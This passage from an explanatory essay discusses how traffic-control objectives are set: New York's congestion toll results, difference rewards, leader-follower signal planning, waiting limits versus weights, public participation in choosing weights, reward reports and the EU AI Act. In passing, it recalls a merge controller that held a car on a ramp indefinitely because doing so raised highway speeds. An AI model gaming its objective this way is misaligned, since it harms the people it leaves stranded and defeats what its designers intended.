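New York has a much coarser toll. Since January 5, 2025, drivers of passenger cars have paid $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street between 5 a.m. and 9 p.m. on weekdays, or between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. on weekends. The night rate is a quarter of that, and two riverside highways are exempt. Taxi passengers pay 75 cents a trip and ride-hail passengers pay $1.50.

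Before New York's congestion toll began, most economists in one survey expected less traffic inside the zone but were unsure about the roads just outside it, where drivers might go to avoid the toll. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) used Google Maps data to measure traffic in both places, and data from other large American cities to estimate how fast New York's traffic would have moved without the toll. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which collects the toll, simply compared 2025 with 2024 in its *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026).

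| | Change in speed | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Streets inside the zone | +11% | Estimate without the toll |
| Main roads leading into the zone | +6.4% | Estimate without the toll |
| Trips into the zone | +3.7% | Estimate without the toll |
| Trips entirely outside the zone | +0.4% to +1.9% | Estimate without the toll |
| Zone and exempt highways, toll hours | +4.6% | January–October 2024 |
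| Bridges and tunnels into the zone, weekday mornings | +23% | January–October 2024 |

Cook and colleagues found little sign that traffic outside the zone slowed to offset these gains. Most of the benefit to drivers came from trips with no toll, because there are so many of them. Twenty trips that each save 15 seconds save as much time as one trip that saves five minutes. Evaluating only the zone would have missed this benefit, just as evaluating only central Cottbus would have missed the harm.

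The 11 percent and 4.6 percent figures can both be right. If they covered the same roads, they would imply that traffic in the zone would have slowed by about 6 percent in 2025 without the toll. This is only a rough reconciliation, because the roads and the data sources differ.

Speeds in the zone were 15 percent higher in the first four months, but the increase fell to 10 percent after that, probably because some drivers came back once they learned that the streets were faster. A new highway lane can lose its whole benefit this way, but a toll keeps discouraging trips even after the streets speed up, so part of the gain can last.

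Later figures are harder to interpret. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026), an article on a small data site, found 3.4 percent fewer weekday entries from March to mid-September 2026 than in the same months of 2025. But the city's measure of yellow-taxi speeds fell to 6.5 miles an hour, the lowest in its open records. Traffic can slow even when fewer vehicles enter, because speed also depends on how far each vehicle drives inside the toll zone and how much road space it has. An official deciding whether the toll works could therefore reach different conclusions from the two measures.

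The toll also differs from marginal cost in how much it charges different users. A driver pays $9 whether they go three blocks to a garage or circle the zone all afternoon, while a ride-hail passenger pays $1.50 for the same three-block trip. Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) argue that this is unfair and ineffective, because private cars are a minority of the traffic inside the zone. SparkyData's breakdown is consistent with their argument, showing cars, pickups and vans down 7 percent in 2026 and taxis and for-hire cars up 2 percent.

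Officials also did not set the toll by calculating delay alone. The MTA board had approved $15, but the governor paused the program in June 2024 and revived it that November at $9. By law, the toll is also meant to fund transit, and it had raised $468 million after expenses by the end of October 2025. These aims can conflict, because a toll that dropped to zero whenever the streets were clear would suit the goal of reducing delay but leave transit short of money.

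### Difference rewards

A traffic signal or data router has no money, but its designer can subtract the same charge from its reward. Wolpert and Tumer (2002), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, developed this approach for computer networks, where each router normally sends data packets along the path that is best for those packets. They wanted each router to pursue its own reward and still improve the whole network.

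Let G be the score of the whole system, such as total travel time with a minus sign. The reward for agent i is

Dᵢ = G(everyone's actions) − G(everyone's actions without i's).

Researchers now call this a difference reward. Wolpert and Tumer named it "wonderful life utility", after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees the world as if he had never been born. The second term doesn't depend on what agent i does, so any action that raises the agent's reward raises the whole system's score by the same amount.

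When the link opens in Braess's network, three drivers are using each old route, and one driver on the B route considers switching. Without this driver, the other five would need 393 minutes in total.

| | Stay on the B route | Switch to the link |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's own time | 83 min | 81 min |
| Delay added to the other five | 22 min | 50 min |
| Total for all six | 498 min | 524 min |
| Difference reward | −105 | −131 |

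A driver switches if they count only the first row, but an automated vehicle trained on the last row stays because its reward includes the delay it causes, as a marginal-cost toll would.

Giving every agent the full score G would also align them with the whole system. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025) does roughly this by training nine signals on the sum of their local rewards. But in a large system, each agent's effect on G is hard to separate from the other agents' effects. The altruistic fleet in Csömör had this problem, with about 200 vehicles sharing each reward. Subtracting the second term removes much of this noise.

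Wolpert and Tumer tested the idea on simulated networks of 5 to 18 routers, including Braess's network with the travel times used above. The table gives the average cost per packet.

| Load | Shortest path, without link | Shortest path, with link | Difference reward, without link | Difference reward, with link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.5 | 31.0 | 55.6 | 31.0 |
| 2 | 61.0 | 52.0 | 61.1 | 51.7 |
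| 3 | 66.5 | 73.0 | 66.7 | 64.5 |
| 4 | 72.0 | 87.4 | 72.3 | 73.4 |

At a load of 3, the link raised costs for shortest-path routers but lowered them for routers trained on the difference reward. At a load of 4, it raised costs by 21 percent for the shortest-path routers and by less than 2 percent for the trained routers. Across all the networks, costs were up to 32 percent higher with shortest-path routing than with the trained routers, even though the shortest-path routers were given the exact cost of every path and the trained routers used estimates.

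For about half of the learning routers' decisions, though, the researchers replaced the simple learning method with a calculation that used full knowledge of the traffic on every router. They meant this to stand in for a better learning method. Without the calculation, the routers did worse than shortest-path routing on the largest network.

*MATE* (2026) uses difference rewards to train agents that divide data traffic among several paths. During training, a single program learns to predict the whole network's score. Each agent's reward comes from comparing the predicted score for its action with the average predicted score for some alternative actions, so nobody has to rerun the network without that agent.

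For road traffic, *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) found that automated vehicles in a toy network learned good routes faster when their reward included marginal cost. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, then tried it on the street networks of Ingolstadt in Germany and Provins in France. Each vehicle's reward was

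−(own travel time) − β × (time added to everyone else's trips),

where β sets how much other people count. In Ingolstadt, when 40 percent of vehicles were automated and selfish, everyone else's trips became 1.7 percent longer. Including the second term cut this to 1.1 percent, and the automated vehicles also got faster.

A larger β could help human drivers further, but it made trips longer for the automated vehicles and sometimes for traffic overall. This may be because the second term is noisy, since it adds up small changes in hundreds of other trips. The term also takes a lot of computation, because the simulator has to rerun each day without each automated vehicle in turn. For 400 vehicles and 10,000 training days, that means four million extra runs. Psarou and colleagues got similar results by calculating the term only for the vehicles whose routes affected traffic the most.

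Those reruns keep everyone else on the same routes. Wolpert and Tumer's calculation likewise leaves out how other routers change their decisions in response. A difference reward can therefore account for the delay an agent causes today but leave out the traffic its choice attracts next month.

### Planning for the routes drivers will take

A city could instead predict how drivers will respond before it changes a signal. Economists call this situation a Stackelberg, or leader-follower, game. The city moves first and drivers respond, so the city should choose the move that works best once drivers have responded. *Differentiable Bilevel Programming for Stackelberg Congestion Games* (2022) cites work on this kind of traffic control going back to 1985.

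*An algorithm for bilevel optimization with traffic equilibrium constraints* (2023) describes signal timing as one such problem. If y stands for all the signal timings and x*(y) for the traffic on each road after drivers have settled, the city chooses y to minimize

Σ x*(y) · t(x*(y), y),

summed over all roads. The problem is "bilevel" because one optimization sits inside another: each time the city considers a timing, it has to work out the drivers' best choices. An ordinary adaptive controller puts the traffic it measures now in place of x*(y).

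The difference is large in the earlier example of a narrow and a wide road that meet at one signal. By the same delay formula, these are the trip times once drivers have settled:

| Green for the narrow road, per minute | Trip time |
|---|---|
| 48 s | 2.11 min |
| 30 s | 1.25 min |
| 16 s | 1.12 min |
| 0 s | 1.01 min |

An equisaturation controller that starts at 48 seconds moves toward 50 and jams the junction. A planner who calculated the whole table would give nearly all the green to the wide road, whatever the signal was doing before. (The P0 policy ends up at 16 seconds without any forecast.)

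Each row requires computing a new user equilibrium. That is easy for two roads, but a city has thousands, with different demand at every hour. If 100 signals each had only ten possible splits, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. Algorithms avoid trying them all by making a series of small improvements, but they can stop at a timing that no small change improves, even if a very different one would be much better. Some timings also have more than one equilibrium, so the planner has to guess which one drivers will reach. The result also depends on how accurately the planner has modeled drivers' route choices.

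*Controlling Traffic without Tolls* (Kosay, Saltan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for junctions without traffic lights that avoids some of these difficulties. Connected vehicles request a slot, and a roadside computer generally serves earlier requests first. A planner shifts the recorded request times according to each vehicle's route, which makes some routes slightly slower and others slightly quicker. The shift at each junction has a fixed maximum. Under the paper's assumptions, each set of shifts leads to essentially one traffic pattern, so the planner doesn't have to guess which of several will occur.

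On a simplified map of Sioux Falls, a standard test case, this closed up to 71 percent of the gap between user equilibrium and system optimum. If drivers' own choices made travel 10 percent slower than the optimum, closing 71 percent of the gap would leave it about 3 percent slower. The planner calculates the shifts in advance from a model of the traffic, so they would suit a typical rush hour better than the aftermath of a crash.

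A leader can also help when it controls only some of the drivers. In Stackelberg routing, which *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021) reviews, a central authority directs the drivers who comply, taking into account the selfish choices of the rest. Suppose 20 percent of drivers in Pigou's example comply. If the authority divides them evenly between the roads, everyone else takes the quick road and the average trip takes 0.91 hours. If it anticipates this and sends all the compliant drivers down the slow road, the average is 0.84 hours. But their trips then take 1 hour while everyone else's take 0.8 hours, so to keep them complying the authority would have to rotate which drivers it sends down the slow road or compensate them.

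### A limit on waiting or a heavier weight

Total travel time can improve while a few people wait much longer. A designer who wants to prevent this can weight those people's waiting time more heavily in the objective or set a maximum wait. The two methods can produce the same timing in one hour and very different timings in the next.

Suppose a signal with a 120-second cycle serves a main road and a side street that carries 200 people an hour. The controller minimizes total personal delay, using the delay formula from the earlier example of cars and buses. The longest wait on the side street is the length of its red light, which the city wants to keep to about 80 seconds. Its engineers find that tripling the weight on side-street delay achieves this at midday.

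| | Quiet | Midday | Rush hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per hour on the main road | 300 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| **Longest side-street wait** | | | |
| No protection | 72 s | 103 s | 111 s |
| Triple weight | 40 s | 80 s | 96 s |
| 80-second limit | 72 s | 80 s | 80 s |
| **Total delay per hour (person-hours)** | | | |
| No protection | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Triple weight | 2.6 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 80-second limit | 2.0 | 3.7 | 5.9 |

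The triple weight favors the side street more than necessary in quiet hours, which delays main-road traffic, and it fails to keep waits under 80 seconds at rush hour. The 80-second limit changes nothing in quiet hours. At rush hour it keeps waits within the limit but nearly doubles total delay compared with no protection. To get the same rush-hour timing from a weight, the city would have to count each minute of side-street delay as six minutes of main-road delay.

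With a weight, the city sets how much one person's time counts against another's and accepts the resulting wait, whereas a limit caps the wait regardless of the delay to everyone else. A limit suits cases where waiting beyond some point is unacceptable, such as when a queue blocks an ambulance station. It is also easier to explain and to check with a stopwatch. The delay it causes others is harder to see, and Minnesota's four-minute limit caused the most delay when the freeway was busiest. Engineers can calculate the weight that a limit implies at each hour, six in this case, and publish it alongside the limit.

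A weight also lets a controller increase one harm if something else improves enough. The merge controller that parked a car on the ramp left it there indefinitely because doing so raised highway speeds. A limit on ramp waits would have prevented this, provided the detectors counted the parked car.

### One objective for the whole city?

Every example of the system optimum assumes a planner who takes everyone into account. Such a planner would leave Braess's link empty at rush hour and would not treat moving a queue to the next junction as an improvement. New York's results also support using a network-wide measure, since most of the benefit was outside the tolled area.

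Running the whole network from one controller is much harder to defend. Kosay and colleagues consider it impractical and unreliable, because junctions have to make safety-critical decisions in real time. Wolpert and Tumer warn that a central manager is brittle and scales badly. If the only controller fails, or its objective contains a mistake like those in the merge experiments, the problem affects the whole city instead of the single junction that a local controller runs.

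Engineers can separate network-wide coordination from local control. In Kosay and colleagues' design, the planner sets the shifts for the network in advance and each junction schedules its own vehicles. *MATE* trains agents on the whole network's score, but each agent then acts on what it can observe locally. A city could do something similar with existing signals by letting them adapt second by second within limits that a central office reviews every few months against total travel time.

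Someone must still decide what the total should include. A single formula has to set how much a bus passenger's minute counts relative to a driver's, or how much faster commutes count relative to quiet streets. The disputes involving Boston's parents and Leonia's neighbors were about priorities like these. Separate local objectives don't resolve such conflicts either, because each district can improve its own score by making conditions worse in the next.

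Even if a city's residents agreed on a formula, the city could not impose it on every controller, because Google, Waze and the fleet operators choose routes by their own objectives. Kosay and colleagues note that attempts to steer drivers with selected information may fail when several companies provide it. If one app sends people on a detour for the common good, they can open another. Tolls and delays at junctions are harder to avoid because they change the trip itself. A driver entering Manhattan pays the $9 toll no matter which app chose the route.

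## Giving the public a part in setting the objective

Engineers, suppliers and officials usually decide how much each person's time counts in a traffic signal's objective, but the people who wait at the lights could help decide. One of the most thorough attempts to let people set an algorithm's priorities comes from a food charity in Pittsburgh.

### How a charity's users set the weights

412 Food Rescue takes calls from shops that have food about to expire, chooses a food pantry, shelter or similar organization to receive it, and finds a volunteer to drive it there. Dispatchers used to choose the recipients by hand, and each handled more than 100 donations on a busy day. They often chose whatever was convenient, so 20 percent of the recipient organizations got 70 percent of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would spread the food more fairly. But donors are often in wealthier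 areas, so sending food where people need it most can mean longer drives for volunteers.

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, describe how the people involved settled this trade-off over a year. The participants were 3 employees, 8 people from recipient organizations, 6 volunteers and 6 donors. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary organizations should get a donation. The organizations differed in travel time, poverty rate, weeks since the last donation and five other factors. Software then estimated how much each factor mattered to that person, giving every organization a score of

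β₁ × (travel time) + β₂ × (poverty rate) + …,

with one term per factor. The method assumes that people usually pick the option with the higher score but sometimes deviate at random, and it looks for the weights that best explain their answers.

Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rule, then compared it with the learned model without knowing which was which. Ten preferred the learned model and five preferred their own rule. On 50 new questions, the learned models matched people's answers 83 percent of the time on average, compared with 78 percent for the written rules. One employee's written rule favored poor neighborhoods, while her answers to individual cases favored short drives. The weights therefore depend partly on how researchers ask for them.

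For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipient organizations, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. If there are m organizations, the first in a ranking earns m − 1 points, the second m − 2, and so on down to zero. A dispatcher sees the twelve highest-scoring organizations and makes the final choice. All but one of the participants thought that some groups should have more say than others. On average, they gave the staff 46 percent of the votes, recipient organizations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. Because there were only three employees, each employee's vote counted about eight times as much as a donor's.

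A city could ask similar questions about a junction. In the earlier example with 900 cars and 30 buses an hour, the timing that counts people instead of vehicles adds 8.1 seconds for each of the 1,080 people in cars and saves each of the 1,200 bus passengers 16.9 seconds. Anyone who prefers it on those grounds values a second of a bus passenger's time at no less than 43 percent of a second of a car occupant's, and further questions could narrow the figure. The charity's software took about five seconds per donation, which is too slow for many signal decisions, so a city would more likely use the answers to set the weights in advance.

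### Allocations and trust

Lee and colleagues tested the combined models on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had already allocated in 2018.

| | Dispatchers | Combined models |
|---|---|---|
| Donations to the median recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
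| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The models spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poor areas, with slightly shorter drives. In this replay, however, recipients could not turn food down, and trips did not depend on volunteers agreeing to them. The comparison also does not show how much of the gain came from participation. A formula written by the staff alone might have done as well, since any rule that favors organizations with few recent donations will spread donations more evenly.

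The effect on trust was more clearly due to taking part. All the participants interviewed for *WeBuildAI* said that including several groups made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer and more trustworthy. Eight came to view the charity more favorably, some because they had found the choices hard themselves. One volunteer trusted it less after seeing how little weight the staff gave to poverty and access to food, but she still considered the algorithm fair.

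The participants had volunteered for several sessions with the researchers. All but one were white, and none were clients of the food pantries. The study did not test whether people who had not built a model would trust the system, and a city would also need the trust of hundreds of thousands of such residents. The charity had not yet started using the system when the paper appeared.

The exercise also corrected the staff's assumption that volunteers cared most about short drives. Several volunteers' models gave the recipients' needs as much weight. One employee suggested that the charity had mostly been hearing from people with complaints.

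### Three voting rules, three signal plans

The voting rule can decide the result. Suppose 100 residents rank three plans for a junction: long green lights for the main road, priority for buses, and short waits for pedestrians.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 drivers | Main road | Buses | Pedestrians |
| 30 pedestrians | Pedestrians | Buses | Main road |
| 25 bus passengers | Buses | Pedestrians | Main road |

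The same rankings produce a different winner under each of three voting rules. If the plan with the most first choices wins, the city adopts the main-road plan. Under the Borda rule, the bus plan wins with 125 points, against 90 for the main-road plan and 85 for the pedestrian plan. A runoff between the two plans with the most first choices excludes the bus plan, and the pedestrian plan beats the main-road plan by 55 votes to 45.

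The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule avoids every problem of this kind. When there are three or more options, no way of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can always meet four conditions:

- It works for any rankings people might submit.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
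- No single person's ranking always decides the outcome.

The Borda rule breaks the third condition here. It ranks the main-road plan above the pedestrian plan, but if the city withdraws the bus plan, the pedestrian plan wins 55 to 45.

Public votes on objectives can still be meaningful despite Arrow's theorem. The theorem doesn't apply to a majority vote between two options. Majority voting also gives a consistent ranking when the options lie on a single scale and each person prefers options closer to their favorite. The example fits this pattern if the bus plan lies between the other two, and the bus plan does beat each of them head to head, by 55 to 45 and 70 to 30. The choice of the longest acceptable wait at a ramp meter fits the pattern naturally.

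The theorem also applies only to rankings. A city that asks for numerical weights gets more information, but it has to assume that ten points from one resident mean the same as ten from another. Whichever method it uses, the city should choose the rule for combining answers before it sees them, because officials who know the answers could pick the rule that produces the plan they want.

### When survey weights change nothing

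A much larger project formally included public opinion in the objective, but this had almost no effect on the result. For *A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries*, Guan, Mangat and colleagues (2025) worked with a North Carolina district of more than 50,000 students. Their software redrew the areas served by 67 schools to shorten drives, mix richer and poorer students, keep classmates together and make the areas compact.

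More than 8,400 people answered a survey about their priorities. For each school, the researchers weighted the first three aims by how many respondents connected with it put each one first. Over half of the respondents were white, compared with about a third of the district's students, so the researchers adjusted the weights to match each school's racial makeup.

They then ran the software with the survey weights and with equal weights. For elementary schools, both versions cut the average drive from 2.20 miles to 2.12 and an index of economic segregation from 0.62 to 0.57. The weights had no significant correlation with what happened at individual schools. One likely reason is that the people who most wanted integration were often connected with schools in the urban core, where the neighboring schools were also poor and limits on travel distance ruled out most alternatives.

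Decisions about what to include in the objective mattered more. Respondents most often ranked a school's academic grade first, but Guan and colleagues left it out because the district can change how well a school performs. One district employee asked whether the software could avoid splitting more groups of classmates between schools, and two of the three draft maps the district published used that limit.

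Weights can make more difference to traffic signals. *EvoSignal* (2026) uses a language model to help design signal-control programs that score well on a weighted objective. In one simulated case, putting more weight on travel time and queues produced a program that cut average travel time from 278 seconds to 272 but raised waiting time from 34 seconds to 42. The weights determine which of the two programs ranks first. *SIGMA* (2026) compared seven sets of weights for another signal controller, and none was best on every measure. A city could run tests like these before it pays for a survey. If all the plausible weights lead to nearly the same timings, it should ask the public about limits or about what the objective leaves out.

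### What people want from transport

Dutch officials first consulted the public about particular projects, such as a new high-speed railway. The transport ministry then asked people about its overall goals. In *How do citizens prioritize the accessibility goals of the Dutch national government* (Mouter, Mulder and de Vries, 2025), 6,784 people moved sliders to give each of 14 goals more or less attention. Their limited budget of effort let them give "much more attention" to at most three goals. Researchers call this a participatory value evaluation, because participants face the same kind of trade-off as a policymaker.

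A representative panel of about 3,000 people included among its highest priorities easy access to places such as hospitals and schools, affordable travel, and access for people with disabilities. Shorter travel times came near the bottom. In 26 of 300 written comments on that goal, people said shortening travel times wasn't the government's job.

That is a reason to doubt that delay should be a city's only objective. But the survey was about national policy, and someone who ranks shorter trips low may still object to another minute at a red light. Stated priorities also don't always predict choices. *How to build a campfire?* (2026) describes a survey on home heating in which people who gave the most points to low costs still generally chose individual heating solutions, which cost more.

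Two officials told Mouter and colleagues that the results helped the ministry focus its national plan on basic access. About half of the participants said they would be more willing to accept decisions if the government consulted many citizens this way. All three researchers are affiliated with Populytics, a company that runs such consultations, so an independent evaluation would be stronger evidence.

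### Low turnout and organized groups

The usual objection to public participation is that few people take part and those who do are unrepresentative. A 2024 referendum in Haarlem, in the Netherlands, had both problems. The city wanted to extend paid parking to 11 more neighborhoods, and 81.6 percent of voters said no. *Removing resistance?* (de Vries, 2025) reports that turnout was only 37 percent, so about 30 percent of eligible voters rejected the plan. People under 35 and people without a car were underrepresented. Some stayed home because they thought a vote about parking didn't concern them.

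Haarlem also ran a value evaluation with more than 10,000 participants and a representative sample. It sorted residents into four groups, and only 10 percent belonged to the one that put cars first. This doesn't overturn the referendum because, as a local action group pointed out, a resident can want more green space and still reject a particular parking charge. But the council learned more from the survey about which changes residents would accept than it could have from a yes-or-no vote.

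Random sampling helps with low turnout. The Dutch ministry also ran an open consultation, in which 86 percent of participants were highly educated, compared with 38 percent of the panel. The two groups agreed on most goals, but the open group cared more about sustainable travel and less about cheap freight. Officials relied mainly on the panel and used the open consultation to see which groups might organize for or against a policy. A city could likewise take its weights for signals from a random sample and use open meetings to find problems the survey missed.

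In *AGORA*, Cho and Wu (2026) tested whether the mix of people at a meeting changes a bus network. At each meeting, language models played eight of 64 invented residents, who criticized and voted on a planner's proposals. Meetings dominated by car owners, affluent seniors or people who depend on transit led to networks with similar average results. On the smaller of two test networks, representative meetings tended to leave the smallest gaps between groups. Requiring each plan to meet minimum standards for service and fairness made the results there depend less on who attended, but most plans for the larger network failed the same standards.

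This is weak evidence about real meetings, since one language model playing eight people may produce less disagreement than eight people would. Cho and Wu present the system as a way to test procedures, not as a replica of public behavior. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) goes further by using language models to represent Chicago neighborhoods in a ranked vote on transit policies. This gives residents no say, though it might help a city find faults in a ballot before sending it out.

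Even in a representative sample, the majority can outvote a minority. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses the assignment of students to schools to argue that methods based on individual preferences may hold back social justice. At a junction, a majority might want crossing times too short for people who walk slowly. A city can protect them by setting a minimum crossing time that the controller must respect however people vote on the weights.

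Organized groups might also answer dishonestly. Lee and colleagues thought this would be almost pointless in their system, because each person's model votes on many donations that nobody can predict. Their argument is weaker for traffic signals, because residents know which street they live on and similar choices recur at the same junction every day. Selecting participants at random limits what a group can gain from dishonest answers, because its members can't choose to be in the sample.

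### Judging timings in advance

Most people can't work out what a three-second change to a green split will do, and engineers often can't either once drivers change their routes. So the public should judge results instead of settings. A survey can describe how long each group would wait and how much traffic would use each street, but those forecasts have to account for drivers changing their routes. Ignoring this would have made the new link in Braess's network look worthwhile, even though it lengthens everyone's trip.

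People can judge a change better after they have tried it. In the Japanese experiment with Braess's network, most students wanted the extra link beforehand, but few wanted to keep it after using it. A city could run new timings for several months, publish how long each group waited and then ask the public again. It would have to commit in advance to restoring the old timings if people rejected the new ones, or the second vote would have little effect.

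### Reward reports

People can only judge an objective if they know what it is. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposed a document, written before a learning system is used, that sets out what the system optimizes. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, developed the idea into a record that designers keep updating, because a system's effects change as it learns and people respond to it. Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022), in *Designing societally beneficial Reinforcement Learning (RL) systems*, described a template with six parts, followed by a log of changes. The right-hand column below shows one way a city could fill it in for a traffic signal.

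| Part of the report | Possible contents for an adaptive signal |
|---|---|
| System details | The junctions, the supplier and the software version |
| Optimization intent | The objective, its weights and the reasons for them |
| Institutional interface | Who is likely to gain or wait longer, and where they can complain |
| Implementation | What the detectors count and what they miss |
| Evaluation | Delay for each group, including on nearby streets |
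| Maintenance | Who reviews the objective, when, and which results would lead to a change |

The log is particularly useful for traffic, because drivers' route changes are hard to predict when engineers write the objective. If the city had recorded that it expected no extra traffic on a side street, a later count could show that the assumption was wrong. The researchers' traffic example is a hypothetical deployment of automated vehicles at a merge. It uses the same Flow simulator as the experiments in which a controller stopped cars on a ramp. A report can reveal a poor objective, but it doesn't give residents the power to change it.

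No city appears to publish reward reports for its traffic signals. The nearest equivalents are public algorithm registers, which Amsterdam and Helsinki opened in 2020. Their entries describe in plain language what a system is for, what data it uses and how people supervise it. One of Amsterdam's first entries covered automated parking checks. These entries are less specific than a reward report, which would include the weights in the objective and a history of changes to them.

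### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) makes some of this documentation compulsory for high-risk systems, which include AI that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic. An amendment postponed the duties for these systems until December 2, 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Not every traffic-control system will count as a safety component. The Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect people or property but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. Software that detects a person still on the crossing and holds the cars at red would probably qualify. Software that only decides how to divide green time between approaches might not, especially if separate equipment prevents conflicting greens. Older systems such as SCOOT may fall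 outside the Act altogether, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, test their systems and make human oversight possible. They must also document what the system is "designed to optimise for" and the reasons for the main design choices, which is much of what a reward report contains. But this technical documentation is for regulators, and suppliers don't have to publish it.

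The Act also exempts road-traffic systems from several provisions that would help the public. Unlike with most other high-risk AI, public bodies don't have to assess the effects of these systems on fundamental rights before using them. People affected by a decision have no right under the Act to an explanation of it, and suppliers register the systems nationally instead of in the EU's public database.

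The Act does not require a city to count people instead of vehicles, measure delay across the whole network or consult residents about the weights. A controller could comply while giving no weight to pedestrians' waiting time, as long as its supplier and the city managed the risks to pedestrians' safety and rights. A city that wants residents to help choose the objective would have to put that in its own rules and require the supplier to disclose the weights and let the city change them.
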